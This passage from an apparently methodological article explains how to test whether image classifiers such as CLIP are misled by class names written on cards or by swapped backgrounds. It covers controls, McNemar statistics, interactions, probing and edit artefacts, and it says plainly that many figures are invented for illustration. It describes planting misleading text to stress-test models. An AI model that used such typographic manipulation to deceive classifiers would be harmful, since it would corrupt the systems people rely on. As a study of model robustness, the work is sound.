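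Two more sets of 2,400 pictures replace or remove the object. In one, a drum of about the same size replaces the teapot, while the card and background stay the same. In the other, the program leaves the object out. Leaving it out requires no mask, so it avoids the kind of artefact that made ResNet-50 classify an empty web as a garden spider.

### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
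|---|---|
| Pseudoword against blank card | Any lettering disturbs the model |
| Another class's name against pseudoword | The model follows what the word names |
| Matching word against pseudoword | A correct word helps the model |
| Another class's background against the typical one | The model uses the background |
| Either of these against the neutral background | The typical background helps, or the other one harms |
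| A different object in the same place | The model ignores the object |
| No object | The word or background is enough for the answer |
| Object pasted back into its own photograph | Cutting and pasting changes the answer |

The pseudoword has to stay off the list of labels, because CLIP chose "zarp" every time Teker and colleagues offered it as an answer.

Leaving out the matching condition can also lead to a wrong conclusion. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) describes models that judged whether sentences were literal or figurative, with no image, a matching image or a misleading one. In most cases, adding a matching image shifted the judgements more than replacing it with a misleading one did. Researchers who compared only the misleading image with no image would have attributed the effect of adding any image to the misleading content.

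A neutral background is difficult to find. Li used flat grey as a reference and found that 20 classifiers were 5.5 points less accurate on aeroplanes against the sky than against grey, although sky is a typical background for aeroplanes. Grey gives no hint about the object, but it also contains nothing that competes with it. Even a concrete wall lowered accuracy on aeroplanes by 26.9 points compared with grey. In a test from *ImageNet-E* (2023), backgrounds with a leopard pattern or similar textures lowered accuracy by up to 35.52%, and one network mistook a goldfish on a patterned background for a dishwasher.

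Comparing the typical background with the other class's background is therefore safer, since both are real scenes with a pasted object. To check the neutral background, the experimenter can leave the object out and see whether the model still favours one of the ten classes.

A background that often appears with an object doesn't necessarily help a model recognise it either. Buildings were the most harmful background for aeroplanes in Li's test, even though they appear in 37% of the aeroplane pictures in COCO, the collection that supplied the photographs.

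### Why the model needs the full list of labels

The model should choose from all its labels, such as the 1,000 ImageNet classes, because a shorter list can hide its first choice, as Kim et al. found in the shape and texture test. Li's scoring compares only the eight object classes, so a classifier can get an aeroplane right even if its first choice among all 1,000 labels is something else.

For each picture, the experimenter records whether the answer names the object, the word, the background's class or something else. If the model labels the teapot on the slope "ski", the background probably supplied the answer. The answer "coffeepot" suggests that the model responded to the object but confused it with a similar one. *Concept Regions Matter* found that this was the most common kind of error CLIP made on animals. The background can contribute to such confusions too, so the experimenter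 should compare how often "coffeepot" occurs on each background.

The experimenter also records the lead, which here is the score for "teapot" minus the score for "banjo".

### Testing the effect of the word

All the results in this part and the next are invented, except where a source is named. Suppose that a model sees the 200 objects on their typical backgrounds. It names 180 correctly with a blank card and 120 with another class's name on the card:

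| | Right with another class's name | Wrong with another class's name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with blank card | 118 | 62 | 180 |
| Wrong with blank card | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, a drop of 30 points. To test whether chance could explain the drop, McNemar's test uses only the 64 photographs for which the result changed. If the word made no difference, changes in each direction would be equally likely, as with 64 tosses of a coin. With $b=62$ changes from right to wrong and $c=2$ from wrong to right, the statistic is

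$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(62-2)^2}{64}=56.25$$

If changes in either direction were equally likely, there would be 32 each way on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The observed 62 is 7.5 standard deviations above that, and 7.5² is 56.25. Chance alone would produce such an imbalance less than once in a trillion experiments. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains why this test is better than one that treats the two proportions as if they came from separate samples.

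The statistic doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the experimenter should also report an interval for the drop. With $n=200$ photographs, its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{64-18}}{200}\approx 0.034$$

A 95% interval therefore runs from about 23 to 37 points.

When few answers change, the $\chi^2$ formula is less reliable. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p test over the traditional exact test, which is too cautious. The mid-p test counts half the probability of the result that occurred, plus the full probability of more extreme ones. For seven changes in one direction and one in the other, the exact test gives a probability of 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039.

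The other cards help explain the 30 points. If the model gets 174 right with a pseudoword, the presence of any lettering accounts for 3 points and the name of another class for the remaining 27. If it gets 186 right with the matching word, the difference between the matching and conflicting words is 33 points, because it includes both the help from the matching word and the harm from the conflicting one.

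Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured the effect of pasted words by subtracting a model's error when the word named the object in the picture from its error when the word named an absent object. They call this difference reliance, although it measures the effect of a misleading cue rather than the effect of removing the cue.

A drop of 30 points is easy to detect with 200 photographs, but detecting small effects requires many more. In a simulation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), McNemar's test detected a small difference between two models about 25% of the time with 500 examples and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000.

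The 2,400 pictures come from 200 objects and a limited number of backgrounds, so they are not 2,400 independent examples. Li therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling whole source photographs, of both objects and backgrounds, and recalculating the result 2,000 times. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) also treats the source image as the unit of analysis. With only ten classes, one very effective word could affect 20 photographs, so the experimenter should also report each class separately.

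### Whether word and background interact

Word and background interact if the word does more harm on one background than on another. Suppose that the model has these accuracies:

| Background | Blank card | Another class's name | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Typical of another class | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two drops:

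$$I=(80-30)-(90-60)=20\text{ points}$$

To estimate the uncertainty of this difference, the experimenter calculates it for each photograph, scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and then resamples the photographs. If the standard deviation across the 200 photographs is 0.7, the standard error is $0.7/\sqrt{200}$, or about 5 points, and the interval runs from about 10 to 30 points. Matching the precision of the 30-point drop would take more than twice as many photographs.

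*Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) uses the same calculation to compare two tasks with and without a hint. In one pilot, a model scored 85.4% on both tasks without a hint. One hint lowered its score on the first task to 66.7% and raised its score on the second to 88.5%, an interaction of 21.9 points. The pilot used only 12 images, so resampling by image would matter there too.

An interaction in accuracy doesn't prove that the model combines the cues in a special way. Suppose the model simply adds points. The teapot gives "teapot" 5 points, the kitchen gives it 2 more, and the card gives "banjo" 6. In the kitchen, "teapot" wins 7 to 6. On the snowy slope, it loses 5 to 6. The word on the card reduces the lead of "teapot" over "banjo" by 6 points in both scenes, but changes the answer only on the slope. The experimenter should therefore calculate the interaction for the lead as well as for accuracy.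 In this example, the interaction for the lead would be zero.

Mohammad and Younis assume that the effects of different cues are additive, which they list as a limitation of their method. Across 18 models, they found no clear relationship between sensitivity to misleading text and sensitivity to misleading context (rank correlation −0.34, interval −0.76 to 0.20), so testing one cue can't replace testing the other.

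### Patterns of answers

Four of the pictures are enough to separate the simplest possibilities:

| Model uses | Teapot, "banjo", kitchen | Teapot, blank card, snowy slope | Drum, "teapot", kitchen | No object, blank card, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | teapot | teapot | drum | no consistent answer |
| Word only | banjo | no consistent answer | teapot | no consistent answer |
| Context only | teapot | ski | teapot | teapot |
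| Object, with some help from context | teapot | teapot, smaller lead | drum, smaller lead | teapot |
| Object, unless a word names a label | banjo | teapot | teapot | no consistent answer |
| All three, with words strongest | banjo | teapot, smaller lead | teapot | teapot |

The last row matches the invented model with 2 points for the object, 4 for the word and 1 for the background. The third row shows that a model can ignore the word without recognising the object. A model that uses only the kitchen also gets the first picture right, but its answer for the drum shows that it isn't recognising the object.

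Because the model has to choose something, "teapot" is a plausible answer for an empty kitchen table and not necessarily a fault. It is a fault if the model also answers "teapot" when a clearly visible drum is on the table and the card is blank.

Real models will mostly give a mixture of these patterns. For example, a model might answer with the word when the object is small and with the object when it is large. The experimenter should therefore report the percentage of each kind of answer, overall and by class. Another useful measure is the percentage of photographs that the model gets right in all 12 versions. A model that is right on 85% of the pictures could get all 12 versions right for only 14% of the photographs if its mistakes were independent, or for 85% if they always involved the same objects.

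### Probing, ablating and retraining

If the model labels the teapot "banjo", a linear probe can test whether the model's activations still contain information about the teapot. The experimenter trains the probe to name objects using 150 of the photographs, but only the versions with a blank card and a neutral background, because matching words or typical backgrounds in other versions would also identify the object. The experimenter then tests the probe on all versions of the other 50 photographs. If versions of the same photograph were in both groups, the probe could succeed by recognising that particular teapot.

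High accuracy from a probe trained on blank cards, on pictures that the model gets wrong, would show that the model encodes the object but bases its answer on something else. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or the writing may have shifted the activations so far that the probe no longer works.

The experimenter can find which activations cause the answer "banjo" by using Wang and Lu's replacement method, with the blank-card version as the matched picture. Setting the activations to zero instead might disturb the model in ways unrelated to the word. If replacing the activations at the card's location changes "banjo" back to "teapot", and replacing those in an equal area elsewhere doesn't, the activations at the card caused the mistake.

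The replacement should start in early layers, before the word's influence spreads. If the intervention targets attention heads, as in the experiments by Hufe and colleagues, the control is to intervene on an equal number of random heads. Wang and Lu kept only pictures in which the cue had a large enough effect, which is reasonable for locating that effect but doesn't show how common it is. In the invented example, the experimenter would report that the intervention covered the 62 photographs for which the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

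Neither method shows where the model learned to follow words. That requires training two models in the same way, except that one correlation is removed from the first model's data. For CLIP, the experimenter could delete words from the first model's captions that also appear as text in the image, and delete the same number of other words at random from the second model's captions. Both models would then train on the same images, unlike the models that Lin and colleagues trained on different selections. If the 30-point drop shrinks to 5 points in the first model but not in the second, words shared by captions and images caused most of the drop in that training set-up. The result should hold for several random starting points, and even then a much larger model may have learned to follow words partly from something else.

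Comparing existing models takes less work but provides weaker evidence. On new photographs, Li's most difficult pairing of objects and backgrounds lowered accuracy by 7.2 points for 15 classifiers trained only on the standard ImageNet collection, and by 4.6 points for five trained on extra data. The extra data may have helped, but the two groups also contained different architectures.

### Limits of edited pictures

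Editing an image can change more than the experimenter intends. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) lists resizing, blending and colour adjustment as sources of such changes, along with the autoencoder that many generators use to compress and rebuild the whole image. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that the autoencoder step accounted for 97% of the change in fine detail outside the edited area. When they restored the original pixels outside that area, the accuracy of two commercial detectors of AI-generated images fell from over 90% to about 55%.

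Those detectors had learned to detect traces of editing, so object classifiers may not respond to them. But the result shows that an edit that seems local can change pixels throughout the picture. A simple precaution when using a generator to change the background or remove an object is to copy back the original pixels outside the edited area.

Several checks can reveal other side effects of editing an image. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* includes a control in which the editor receives a picture but no request to change its content. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the intended area and very little outside it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reversing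 an edit restores the original picture, and whether changing one property leaves others, such as the patient's apparent age, the same.

Another check is to measure how much a harmless "placebo" edit changes the model's answers. In two models that Mohammad and Younis tested, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. Li pasted 800 objects back into their own photographs and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8. On the new photographs, 6 of 20 classifiers failed.

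A classifier that passes Li's check may still have changed many answers, because 40 new mistakes and 40 new successes cancel out. McNemar's statistic has the same weakness, since it is zero whenever $b$ equals $c$. For this control, the experimenter should report the total number of changes, $b+c$, as well as the difference.

Results on edited pictures can still predict results on real ones. Mohammad and Younis ranked nine models by how much pasted words affected them, and the ranking closely matched the one for real handwritten notes in Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs (rank correlation 0.93). Photographing some of the objects with real cards would test whether this experiment's edited pictures are also predictive.

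The choice of classes can change the result substantially. In Li's test, accuracy on new photographs fell from 50.3% with random pairings to 43.7% with the hardest pairing. The largest losses came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, the drop was only 3.0 points. An average over ten classes can therefore depend on one or two combinations.

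Measuring the effect of the hardest combinations on the same pictures used to choose them also exaggerates the effect. On the photographs Li used to choose the pairing, the drop was 7.4 points, with a lower bound of 5.2. Allowing for the search through all 40,320 pairings reduced the lower bound to 1.3. Li therefore relied on the new photographs, where the lower bound was 4.2. An experimenter who tries many words to find the most misleading ones should likewise test them on objects that weren't used to choose them.

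Passing the test shows that these words and backgrounds don't mislead the model about these objects at this size. The model may still depend on a logo on the object, a watermark in the corner or the colour of the teapot, because the experiment changes none of them.
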